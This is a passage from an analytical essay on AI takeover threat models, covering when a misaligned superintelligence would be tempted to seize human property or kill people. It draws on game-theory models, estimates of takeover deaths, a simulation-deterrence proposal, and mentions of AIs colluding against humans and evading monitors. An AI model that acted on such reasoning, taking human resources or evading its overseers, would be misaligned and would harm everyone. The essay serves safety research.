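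Rivalry also gives each AI a reason not to wait for the best moment. If both plan to seize in year 2.5 and only the first to move gets anything, each does better by moving slightly before the other. This pushes the date earlier, towards year 1.7, when the cost of seizing equals the whole prize. The date can be earlier still if coming second is worse than getting nothing. An AI that expects to lose 0.5 if its rival gets the estate will seize as soon as the cost drops below 1.5, in year 1.4, although it would not seize then if it were alone.

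But even if a race gives each AI a reason to get human property quickly, that property may not be worth stealing. People who own 18 times as much as either AI could decide the race by backing whichever one leaves them alone. Buying or borrowing their factories might also be faster than fighting for them. The temptation to seize property early is greatest if humans have already lost their leverage while the AIs are still evenly matched, and it disappears if one AI quickly gains a decisive lead.

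### When patience leads to conflict

Patience favours keeping a promise when the gain from cheating comes all at once, but stolen property can yield an income every year. If it yields $s$ a year, dealing with its owners yields $v$ a year, and seizing has a one-off cost of $C$, the AI gains by seizing when

$$\frac{s - v}{1 - \delta} > C$$

With $s = 3$, $v = 2$ and $C = 8$, an AI with a discount factor of 0.8 keeps its promise because the extra income is worth 5, which is less than $C$. If the discount factor is 0.9, the extra income is worth 10, so the AI seizes the property.

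Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, similarly find that two parties in conflict waste more when they value the future more, when resources can grow faster, when both start out richer, and when fighting is more effective. Hausken (2008), in *Exchange, raiding, and the shadow of the future*, explains that each side in Skaperdas and Syropoulos's model divides its resources between production and arms, and the better-armed side gets more of the joint product. What a side gets in the first period determines its resources in the second, so an early gain compounds.

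McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a related idea in the laboratory. In their model, two sides can share a prize every period, but each must keep paying for arms to protect its position. Or they can fight once, destroying part of that period's prize, after which the winner takes everything and no longer needs arms. If $D$ is the value that the fight destroys and $E$ is what both sides together spend on arms each period, they fight when the discount factor is above

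$$\frac{D}{D + E}$$

The experiment paired up 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair had 100 points to share in each round, and each player spent 30 on "arms". Splitting the points left each player with 20. Either player could insist on a coin toss instead, which destroyed 30 points in the first round but gave the winner all 100 in every later round, with no more arms to buy. The players chose once, at the start, knowing the probability that each round would lead to another. The toss had the higher expected payoff if that probability was above one third.

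Players chose the coin toss 27% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 63% when the chance was 50%, and 66% when it was 75%. Either player could force a toss, so only 8% of pairs settled peacefully when the chance was 75%, compared with 51% when there was none. McBride and Skaperdas took the three probabilities from an earlier experiment by Dal Bó, in which a higher chance of another round made people cooperate more. Dal Bó's players were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a cheated partner could retaliate in the next round, whereas a player who lost the coin toss had no way to respond.

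This is decent evidence that people will fight for a lasting advantage, but it doesn't test compound growth. The prize stayed at 100, and the winner's gain came partly from no longer paying for arms. That saving would matter a lot to two evenly matched AIs, but much less to an AI guarding itself against people who had become nearly harmless. With $E$ at 1 and $D$ at 30, fighting is worthwhile only when the discount factor exceeds 0.97. McBride and Skaperdas mention an experiment by Tingley that is closer to the human case, because one side's bargaining power declines over time. There was also more conflict in that experiment when the future mattered more.

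Growth can also delay a fight. *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) models two parties who each choose, in every period, between enlarging a shared pie and enlarging their own slice. An extra eighth of the pie is worth 1 when the pie is worth 8, and 10 when it is worth 80, so grabbing becomes more attractive as the pie grows. Eventually both sides stop enlarging the pie and fight over shares forever, no matter how patient they are. The side with the smaller slice starts grabbing first, and in the early years of an industrial explosion that side would be the AI.

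The model assumes that each contribution adds a fixed amount to the pie, which weakens its apparent support for a temptation that rises steadily. In an economy of self-copying robots, a bigger pie also grows by more each year, so the reward for cooperating might keep up with the reward for grabbing.

Hausken changes the conflict model by letting the two sides trade as well as raid each other. Faster growth and greater concern for the future then reduce raiding in the first period relative to the second, because resources spent on attack and defence can't be used for production, which leaves fewer resources later. This result about the timing of raids points towards later seizure. The model assumes that each side makes something the other wants, which is a fair description of people and AIs but becomes less accurate once robots can do all the physical work.

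## A sliver of sunlight: whether temptation fades when humans hold almost nothing

In the running example, the AI becomes 2.2 billion times as rich as humanity in year 37.7. This is also the ratio of the Sun's total output to the light that falls on Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thinks that a superintelligence with no concern for people would take even that sliver of light. If he is right, such an AI's temptation to seize human property would level off after the intermediate stage instead of fading.

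### Asking a billionaire for $77

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* responds to a common claim among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky imagines an AI building a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors around the Sun that catches all its light. To leave a hole that let daylight through to Earth, the AI would have to give up one part in 2.2 billion of that light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune was $77, which he would not send you just because he could easily afford it.

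If he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he could buy 2.2 billion things before he ran out, and he still wouldn't have bought most of the things that cost $77. Likewise, an AI with no interest in Earth has no more reason to leave Earth its sunlight than to use that energy for anything else.

Some readers thought a different comparison was fairer, because people would be asking to keep something they already have. Suppose a tycoon takes over your small business, which earned $77 a year, and you ask him to keep paying you that much so you don't starve. A human tycoon would probably agree, but he would do it out of sympathy, which the AI in Yudkowsky's argument lacks.

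People might hope to buy sunlight from a superintelligence. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives the example of Freedonia, which needs six hours to make 10 hot dogs and four hours to make 15 buns, and Sylvania, which needs ten hours for either. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours and end up with the same amount of food as before.

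But the law compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking Sylvania. Sylvanians need food and somewhere to live. If Freedonia could get more out of their land without them, it would gain by removing them. Horses had this problem when cars arrived, because many were no longer worth the cost of their hay. Trade could save people only if they turned their sunlight into more of what the AI values than the AI could make from it, which Yudkowsky thinks would be rather odd. This part of his argument is hard to fault.

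He is less convincing about why the AI would want all the sunlight. His commercial reason is that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI on harder problems makes it more tenacious. When a fault kept the target of a hacking test from starting up, OpenAI's o1 model found a way to start it and got the answer. That shows persistence at an assigned task, but not an endless appetite for energy. His more technical argument is that an AI might end up with a hundred different goals, and it would want all the sunlight if even one of them benefited from every extra bit of energy. That seems plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody has built such an AI.

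Yudkowsky concludes only that the size of the solar system wouldn't protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them, which is a narrower claim than people often take it to be. If the AI did care, the size would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### What a hole would cost

Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but the AI might have to give up more than that. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares explain why in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth must orbit faster, so it takes effort to maintain a gap that moves with Earth and lets sunlight through. Heat from the collectors would also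 cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

The AI could avoid the first problem by leaving a permanent belt free of collectors. If we treat the Sun as a point, about 0.004% of its light would escape through the belt, nearly 100,000 times as much as Earth receives. More collectors farther out could catch most of the light that misses Earth, so how much the AI actually loses depends on the engineering.

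If the AI spared humans, it could lose more from the delay than from the sunlight it gave up. It would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and the ground to build space probes. Holding back would delay the probes, and the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach in the meantime. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that living things are fuel. He says that burning everything alive on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there, though he was recalling an old calculation that he hadn't rechecked. An indifferent AI could use the Sun and would also burn the biosphere, as long as that yielded more energy than it took to collect.

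All these losses come from letting people go on living on a planet, and they have little to do with what people own. Humans might hold a hundred-thousandth of the world's wealth on paper while living on a planet with six trillion trillion kilograms of useful rock. $H$, the human estate in the running example, therefore has to count everything the AI would gain by ignoring people's claims, including their claim to a habitable planet. Humans' relative stake could be far larger than their share of wealth on paper.

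### Small prizes and small costs

Suppose humans own 0.001% of everything. Some participants in forum debates about AI takeover argue that taking so small a share might not be worth even a small effort. Similarly, the rest of the world could rob any small town, but even if everyone were perfectly selfish, the robbers would have to organize and then fight to get the contents of one town.

This works against a superintelligence only if the effort and risk of robbing people still outweigh the value of their property as all three shrink. People's ability to fight back seems unlikely to ensure that on its own. Commenting on Soares's post, Christiano guessed that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 1/450 of the sunlight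 that reaches Earth.

Christiano doesn't think this dooms people, because he thinks the AI would also gain very little by killing them. He guessed that killing everyone would give an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources. Most of that gain is the value of time, since he thought keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year. (He also thought runaway industry was more likely than a Dyson shell to make Earth unlivable.) With so little at stake, even a very faint preference about whether people lived or died would determine what the AI did. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would give up far more than that to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

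The proportional-cost condition from the running example can be used to compare these positions. It weighs the prize, as a share of the AI's wealth, against the risk of losing everything. For Earth's sunlight, the break-even risk is one in 2.2 billion. In Arnault's terms, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $170 billion is an expected loss of $170, which is more than the $77 he would gain. At one in ten billion, the expected loss is $17, so he should take the money. In the running example, the temptation ends in year 36.5 if the risk is one in a billion.

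So Yudkowsky's arithmetic shows that an AI takes the sunlight if doing so has no downside. It can't show that there would be no downside, and very few actions carry a risk of disaster below one in a billion. But leaving people alone also carries risks. Soares expects an AI to worry that humanity will build a second superintelligence, and thinks that taking people apart would be easier than watching them forever. The condition should therefore use the risk of seizing minus the risk of not seizing, which could be negative. Another commenter on Soares's post replied that several superintelligent police officers for every human would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive.

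Nobody can estimate such a difference to the nearest billionth. The decline in temptation after the peak therefore depends on whether any downside of seizing property is larger than this uncertainty and grows with the AI.

### Slight care for humans

Ryan Greenblatt gave estimates for the first candidate in his notes for Redwood Research on how many people would die if misaligned AIs (those whose goals go badly against their developers' intentions) took over. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they eventually control. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains, might take a trillionth.

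He gives an 85% chance that such AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. The motive could be left over from training, or another party that cares about humans, such as an alien civilization, could pay the AIs to spare them. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. An impatient AI might refuse to wait a month, AIs racing each other might have no resources to spare, or an AI might never act on the motive, just as people and organizations usually neglect their smallest priorities. That leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

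After some adjustments, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion kills most people at about 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%. Adding deaths from the takeover itself and a small chance that AIs actively want people dead, he expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

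The estimated 85% chance of slight care matters most here. A reader who accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument put that chance at no more than 10–15%, with most of it coming from possible dealings with aliens and only about 1% from training. The reader argued that an AI would care about actual people only if a great deal of alignment work had succeeded, in which case it wouldn't have taken over. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the chance that slight care exists and suffices from about 70% to 12%.

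Another critic doubts that people would die only as a by-product, arguing that they would fight back once the oceans began to boil, which would give the AI a reason to kill them. Accidental extinction would also require a narrow range of concern for people, enough for the AI to take power without killing them but too little to stop it from killing billions later by accident. The critic expects an average of around 89% of people to die after a takeover, because most takeovers would kill nearly everyone.

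These are all estimates of who survives, and people could survive but lose everything they own. Greenblatt says that an AI with a very slight motive might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter. To protect property, the AI would have to care about more than human survival. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that AIs trained on human culture could learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, and so would leave people alone because they were there first. That respect would protect land and houses better than a concern for survival would, but there is less reason to be confident that AIs would learn it.

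A superintelligence that cared about humans would have no reason to remove that care, since it would be part of what the superintelligence wanted, but it would have a reason to satisfy it using as few resources as possible. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, and expects that such an AI would build an improved imitation of them. He compares this with people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals don't suffer.

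### Other AIs' trust in property

Assadi argues that AIs would hesitate to rob humans for fear of being robbed next. This deterrent grows with wealth, because each AI risks its own property. He compares humans with Alaskans. Leaving out federal property, Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and could easily win the war that followed. He grants that Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse.

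His evidence is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned farmers' crops between 1918 and 1921. The results were so bad that Lenin backed down within a few years. This is good evidence about robbing almost everyone during a civil war, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the strong take what little the weakest group has left.

The effect wouldn't have to be nearly as large, though. If robbing humans made other AIs wary enough to cost the robber even a billionth of its wealth, the robber would lose more than it gained from the sunlight.

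Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect even that much wariness. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of their supplement, they point out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he is a thief. AIs could likewise respect each other's property and still take ours. Instead of relying on each other's track records, they might have better ways to establish trust, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third AI to represent them both. People couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

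Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that either party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He also doubts that AIs would see "AIs against humans" as the natural place to draw a line if they had spent years working in mixed organizations. Amazon is far better at coordinating than a man selling ice cream on the beach, and it doesn't rob him. (The ice cream seller has a state behind him, which humans in this scenario would not.)

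He concedes that the restraint disappears if AIs can coordinate perfectly, so it could weaken just as the sums at risk become large. Better tools for inspecting minds would lower the chance that other AIs misread the theft, and the AIs could lower it further by agreeing beforehand on how to divide what humans own. The expected loss might then stop growing as the AI gets richer. Precedent looks like a real deterrent among many young AIs of similar strength, but a poor basis for predicting how mature ones would behave.

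### Hidden observers

An AI might also hold back because it suspects somebody is watching. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes that if humans ever build a superintelligence that is on their side, they should use a little of their wealth to simulate many societies on the verge of creating AI. A young AI that had just taken over its world then couldn't tell whether that world was real or simulated.

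The simulators would reward an AI with ten real planets if it left people free on Earth and rewrote itself so that it could never harm them. An AI that harmed people, or that investigated whether it was in a simulation before rewriting itself, would get a computer to run on at best.

If $p$ is the chance that the AI is in such a simulation, sparing Earth costs it one planet with probability $1-p$ and gains it ten with probability $p$. An AI that just wants planets should cooperate if

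$$10p > 1-p$$

which means whenever $p$ is above one in eleven.

The reward stays at ten planets however rich the AI becomes, so what it stands to lose by seizing human property does not grow with its wealth and probably shrinks. Matolcsi expects the AI to become surer that its world is real as it expands, since few simulators would build it a whole universe. He therefore wants the commitment made early. If the plan works at all, it works at the intermediate stage, when the AI can already overpower people but can't yet tell whether it is in a simulation. An AI that could delay the commitment could keep people alive until it was clever enough to work out the truth, and then do as it liked.

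Soares doubts that enough human civilizations succeed to buy resources for the ones that fail. In remarks that Matolcsi quotes, he imagines that humanity is 75 quantum coin flips away from success. The branches of reality in which all the flips came up heads would be so rare that, even if they gave away everything, they would struggle to buy the others a single star. The arithmetic is about right, since one civilization could reach roughly four hundred billion billion stars, and dividing that by $2^{75}$ gives about a hundredth of a star. Matolcsi finds such long odds hard to believe. He adds that the simulators could come from any branch that split off in the last 200 years, when the outcome was less settled.

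Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, addresses about 40 arguments of this general kind to the AI. He values the atoms in human bodies at less than one part in a hundred billion of what the AI could have, so even a remote chance of being judged by simulators or aliens should outweigh them. He also argues that an AI can always kill people later but can't bring them back. This gives it some reason to wait before killing anyone, but less reason to wait before taking their land, which it could return.

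An AI might reasonably refuse to act on remote possibilities, since for any hidden judge, someone could make up another who wants the opposite. Turchin answers that the chance of being in a simulation isn't remote and may be above one half. But an AI that treats very small chances as zero will also ignore the one-in-a-billion risk and take the sunlight. Turchin estimates that publishing his message raises humanity's chance of survival by about 1%.

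### A galaxy is still a galaxy

The shares in this debate look negligible as fractions but are large in absolute terms. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay arguing that AIs will probably let humanity live on with very little, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion. A billionth of that is four galaxies. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, Christiano's lower figure of a trillionth comes to 400 million stars. An AI with an insatiable goal would want those stars just as much whether or not it had others.

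This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a small share is unattractive in itself. It doesn't affect the proportional-cost condition, because the possible loss is also measured in galaxies. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing four billion galaxies is an expected loss of four galaxies.

Slight care is more vulnerable. The reader who disagreed with Greenblatt imagines an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. Killing eight billion people is then as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the whole Sun, not just Earth's share of the light, to avoid killing them. But if sparing people delayed its expansion enough to lose a billionth of the reachable universe, it would lose 400 billion stars, and it would let them die instead. Its care protects people only if the delay loses it less than about one part in 50 trillion of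 the reachable universe. An AI willing to devote a fixed share of its resources to humans would not have this problem. Greenblatt measures care in that way, but nobody knows which form any care left over from training would take.

The AI also faces the delay at the beginning, while it is still building on Earth, but doesn't have to give up the sunlight until its shell is nearly finished. This timing is consistent with a danger that comes early and then fades. The forum essay places the remaining risk of extinction in the transition, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. Turchin likewise says the most dangerous type is a "Young AI", which has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent, partly because people might still try to stop it. That gives it a motive separate from wanting what they have.

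Much later, an AI spread over billions of galaxies couldn't lose them all through anything it did on Earth, so the possible loss from a mistake there would stop growing. Even if only one galaxy were still exposed, a one-in-a-billion risk of losing it would equal an expected loss of 100 stars, far more than the light falling on one small planet. Taking that light would be worthwhile only if the AI could get the risk below about one in 200 billion billion. The same calculation applies to any risk from leaving people alone. A galaxy-sized AI that was indifferent to humans would therefore decide almost entirely by which risk it thought was larger, rather than by the value of the sunlight.

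## Models in which weakness never protects humans

An AI that cares nothing for people might still leave their property alone if it were worth little and taking it were risky enough. Three formal models of powerful AI leave out any such lasting risk, so being poor or unimportant does not protect the humans in them once they have lost their strength. The models were built to answer other questions, but each can be used to work out how an AI's temptation to seize human property would change as the AI grew, and whether that temptation could peak at an intermediate stage.

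### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to express mathematically the older idea of instrumental convergence, which is that AIs with very different goals would all tend to want resources, because resources help with almost any goal.

The model's universe has a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Its options depend on the resources it sends there, such as energy, matter or technology. Some actions use up resources, while others produce more. The agent values a final state by adding up how much it values each region, and it picks the plan that leads to the best total. Humans live in one region but make no decisions of their own.

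A plan for a region is a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it borrows and produces more. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually yield more energy than it takes to build them.

Suppose the agent values every state of the human region equally. Let $u$ be the highest total value it can reach elsewhere without taking anything from the humans, and $U$ the total it can reach with the resources from a cheap lunch. If $U > u$, every optimal plan takes resources from the human region. The agent may still take them if it cares slightly about the region. If the best and worst things that could happen there differ in value by $\Delta u$, it takes the resources whenever $U > u + \Delta u$.

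The agent's goals can lead it to leave the region alone if it has no use for more resources, or if it values the region as it stands more than what it could do elsewhere with the region's resources. Caring about the region isn't enough, because an agent that wants the region to be different will rebuild it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or burnt out. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. If the agent is indifferent to the human region, and the other regions started with at least as many 0s as the human region has bits, it burns every bit in the human region, or all but one.

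Suppose the human region has 100 bits, the other regions have 1,000 0s between them, and the agent values those regions equally. Without the humans' bits, the agent gains 500 by burning half of the 0s to turn the other half into 1s. With them, it gains 550. If the other regions had a million 0s, the gains would be 500,000 and 500,050. The human region is worth 50 to the agent in both cases, although its relative value drops from 10% to 0.01%.

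Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are too abundant for powerful agents to bother with humanity. Although it may well be easier to run computers and collect sunlight in space, an agent could do that and strip the Earth as well, so Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth takes more resources than it yields. They find that implausible, since humans already get a surplus of energy from the biosphere with much cruder tools.

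The agent trades with humans as long as trade yields more than taking would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect this while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Once the agent has an action that yields far more than trade and that humans can't prevent, it takes that action with little regard for whether the region stays habitable.

Temptation can rise in this model because technology counts as a resource, so stripping the human region might use up more resources than it yields until the agent has acquired better tools elsewhere. But it is hard to see how temptation could fall for an agent that always has a use for more energy. The model has no chance events, and an action in one region can use up only the resources that the agent sends there. The agent could therefore never lose a factory near Jupiter because an attack on Earth failed, which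 rules out the kind of proportional loss that ends the temptation in the running example. The agent also has no reason to hurry, because it values only the final state. The model can produce a rise to a plateau, but a peak at an intermediate stage would require a different kind of goal or risk.

### The share that humans need

Humans can bargain and fight back in Aydin Mohseni's model, which appears in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. They and the AI divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share $x$. The other quantities are:

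- Capability, $\kappa$, is how much the AI achieves of its goal with each unit of resources.
- Independence, $\theta$, is the fraction of that output it could still produce without human help. It runs from 0 to 1.
- Conflict cost, $\gamma$, is the output that humans can make the AI lose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- Alignment, $\alpha$, is the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1. The rest of the weight goes to its own goal.
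- The share humans need, $x_h$, is the share that leaves them exactly as well off as they were before AI.

Human welfare is $1 - e^{-sx}$, where $x$ is the share of resources humans hold and $s$ is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans hold everything, so $x = 1$, and $s$ is also 1, which gives them welfare of $b_H = 1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. After AI, they reach the same level when $sx = 1$, so $x_h = 1/s$. If AI makes human-held resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before.

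Now take an AI with no concern for humans. If bargaining fails, it produces $\kappa(\theta - \gamma)$. If it leaves humans a share $x$ and keeps their cooperation, it produces $\kappa(1 - x)$. The second amount is larger only if $x$ is below $1 - \theta + \gamma$, so such an AI will leave people as well off as before only if

$$x_h < 1 - \theta + \gamma$$

The right-hand side adds up the two kinds of human leverage. An AI that would lose 30% of its output without people will give up at most 30% of the resources to keep them. When it would lose only 5%, people who need a tenth are in trouble, unless they can also destroy more than 5% of its output. (While the AI still needs people, their share must also be large enough to keep workers and institutions going.)

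Suppose the AI becomes fully independent ($\theta = 1$) and humans can destroy 5 units of its output, however much it produces. Then $\gamma = 5/\kappa$, and the condition becomes $0.1 < 5/\kappa$, so protection ends when $\kappa$ reaches 50. If humans hold the tenth they need, the AI's gain from breaking with them is $0.1\kappa - 5$.

| Capability $\kappa$ | Output humans can destroy | AI's gain from breaking with humans | Gain as a share of full output |
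|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | −4 | −40% |
| 25 | 20% | −2.5 | −10% |
| 50 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 95 | 9.5% |

The AI in this version grows by getting more out of each unit of resources, so humans hold a tenth of everything throughout and neither temptation ever falls. The absolute temptation rises forever, while the relative temptation rises towards a plateau of 10%. The same happens in the running example when people own shares that keep pace with the AI.

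Mohseni's inequality can still produce a middle peak if humans can always threaten 1% of the AI's output while their own productivity keeps rising. When the AI is half dependent on humans and they need a tenth of all resources, they are safe. When it becomes independent, they are no longer safe, because the tenth they need exceeds the 1% they can threaten. Once their productivity reaches 200, they need only 0.5% of all resources and are safe again. Mohseni excludes this case by assuming that the share humans can threaten, $\gamma$, shrinks towards zero as capability grows. That seems reasonable for physical damage by humans, but less obviously so for other proportional costs, such as the distrust of other AIs.

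One of Mohseni's own results also suggests that a small share can protect people. Imagine many AIs, some of which leave humans a share $x_a$ and some of which leave them nothing. The thieves keep more, so they grow faster, unless monitors catch and punish them. If monitors detect a thief with probability $q$ and remove a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources, the thieves spread only if

$$\sigma q < x_a$$

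Protecting a human share of 10% requires an expected punishment of at least 10% of a thief's resources, while protecting a share of 0.1% requires only 0.1%. Because the punishment is proportional to the thief's resources, theft becomes easier to deter as the human share falls. Mohseni doesn't draw this conclusion, and expects detection to get worse as AIs become more capable. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, they may become thieves themselves.

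The leverage condition concerns what the AI would be willing to accept, but people may get much less than that. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power pays people only enough to keep them working, or what they could get by refusing to deal, if that is more. In one of Mohseni's illustrative paths, humans fall below their old standard of living about a quarter of the way along, while the AI's dependence on them protects them until nearly two thirds of the way. People could therefore become poor by agreeing to worse and worse bargains, long before the AI had a reason to seize their property.

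People may not all lose their leverage at once. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until none gains anything from the deal. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a twentieth of the population controls the AI's computing supply and keeps its old standard of living until the AI is 92% independent. Everyone else needs the AI to have an alignment of 0.81 by the time it is half independent, because the calculation assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the small group's advantages, they would need no alignment at that point. Depending on how these advantages are distributed, the middle window could open years earlier for some people than for others, or at about the same time for everyone.

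### How much the AI would have to care

When the AI needs nothing from humans and they can't hurt it, only its concern for them is left. To leave them $x_h$, it must give up $\kappa x_h$ of its goal, which has weight $1 - \alpha$. In return it gets human welfare of $b_H$, which has weight $\alpha$. Leaving them that much can be worthwhile only if

$$\alpha > \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}$$

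With $x_h$ at 0.1, the AI needs an alignment of about 0.94 when $\kappa$ is 100 and about 0.994 when $\kappa$ is 1,000. The required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

Mohseni points out that the figures mean little by themselves because they depend on the units for human welfare and for the AI's goal. They are easier to understand as an exchange rate. At $\kappa = 100$, the AI must value a unit of human welfare about 16 times as much as a unit of its own goal, and at $\kappa = 1{,}000$, about 158 times as much. The same level of care that was enough for a weak AI would therefore not be enough for a strong one.

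This depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. A goal is usually called insatiable if extra resources never lose their value. Mohseni's premise also requires that the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grow without limit relative to its value to humans who have just enough to be as well off as before.

An AI could want more factories forever and still fail to meet this condition. Suppose it expands into space and acquires a thousand times as many resources, but can make no more paperclips from a tonne of steel than before. Humans now need only a thousandth of their former share, but that is the same amount of resources, so sparing them still means forgoing the same number of paperclips, and they need the AI to be just as aligned as before. The condition is met only if the AI gets more and more out of each tonne while humans do not.

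Mohseni reaches a similar result by letting human productivity rise. If $s$ is always a tenth of $\kappa$, then $\kappa x_h$ is always 10, and the lower limit on alignment stays at 0.94 instead of climbing to 0.994 and beyond. But people need land, food and energy, and Mohseni doubts that technology can reduce those needs indefinitely. If everyone lives on one planet with a fixed amount of matter, this is a good reason to doubt that $s$ will keep up with $\kappa$. It matters less if most of the AI's growth happens elsewhere.

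The required alignment also stays lower if the value of the AI's goal doesn't grow with capability. If the whole pool of resources is always worth 1 to the AI, the limit is about 0.14 at every level of capability. Mohseni checked a wider range of cases by computer. Among those in which the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people great harm, the median required alignment was 0.98 when the goal's value grew with capability and 0.51 when it didn't.

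A goal that the AI could finish would change the result more. Suppose the AI wants exactly 100 units of output and gets nothing from any more. As before, it is independent, humans hold a tenth of all resources, and they can destroy 5 units. The AI gains nothing by seizing until $\kappa$ exceeds 50. Its temptation then rises to 5.5 when $\kappa$ reaches 105, where seizure would let it finish its goal. By the time $\kappa$ is 112, it can finish with its own nine tenths of the resources, so the temptation is gone. The temptation therefore peaks at an intermediate stage even in absolute terms, without assuming any risk that grows with wealth.

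It is also rather fragile. An AI that was unsure whether it had made all 100 units, or worried about losing them later, might want the remaining resources as insurance. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI had several goals, one that it could never finish would be enough to keep it wanting more. Mohseni can cite a good deal of theory for the claim that open-ended goals create a demand for resources. But Mohseni assumes that future AIs will value each unit more as they improve, and says that this could be false.

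### Why not simply leave people alone?

In the discussion under his forum essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), which supports legal rights for AIs, Barnett argues that harming humans would become easier as AIs took over the economy, but also less important. He compares humans with hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have reason to fight them. As things are, hardly anyone has such a reason.

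This growing opportunity and fading motive would nearly produce a peak in temptation at an intermediate stage. But the motive Barnett describes is mostly the wish to remove an obstacle, and an AI may still want the land of people who no longer obstruct it. Barnett considers this too, noting that humans kill wild animals by clearing forests without bearing them any ill will. He doubts that AIs would treat people the same way. He would be satisfied with a comfortable retirement, and he thinks that even if AIs could extort money from humans, humans would be better off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would produce so much more.

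Barnett was replying to a critic who argued that the terms offered to humans would worsen over time. The AIs could agree among themselves to take everything humans own, then offer a settlement to avoid the trouble of a war. As war became less risky for the AIs and humans had less to offer, the settlement would shrink. Eventually humans might be offered only a painless death in exchange for not resisting, which would still be better for both sides than a fight. This is a grimmer form of Mohseni's bargaining result, that a deal both sides prefer to war can leave the weaker side with almost nothing.

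Mohseni partly agrees with Barnett. If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything from people, the relationship stops being mutually beneficial when bargaining fails, but people keep what they had before AI. Humans end up worse off only if the AI wants some of the same things they do. Mohseni adds that this could happen without a war, since an AI could outbid people for land, energy and materials.

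Outbidding is a danger distinct from expropriation. A tenant who can no longer afford food is worse off even though nobody has seized anything. Mohseni's reply therefore shows how humans could suffer from an AI that keeps every promise about property, but it gives less reason to think the AI would be tempted to break one.

People might also want more from the AI than property. Mohseni grants that an AI with a limited goal gives up little by satisfying people who want only to consume. But if people also want to be able to correct the AI, they need it to care about them even when its goal is limited. The more effective their corrections would be, the more the AI has to lose by accepting them.

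### Acting before the window opens

People who see a dangerous stage coming may try to stop the AI before that stage begins. Mohseni models this with two periods. After the first, humans can either halt the development of more capable AI and keep their current terms, or continue and have to bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect the new terms to be worse.

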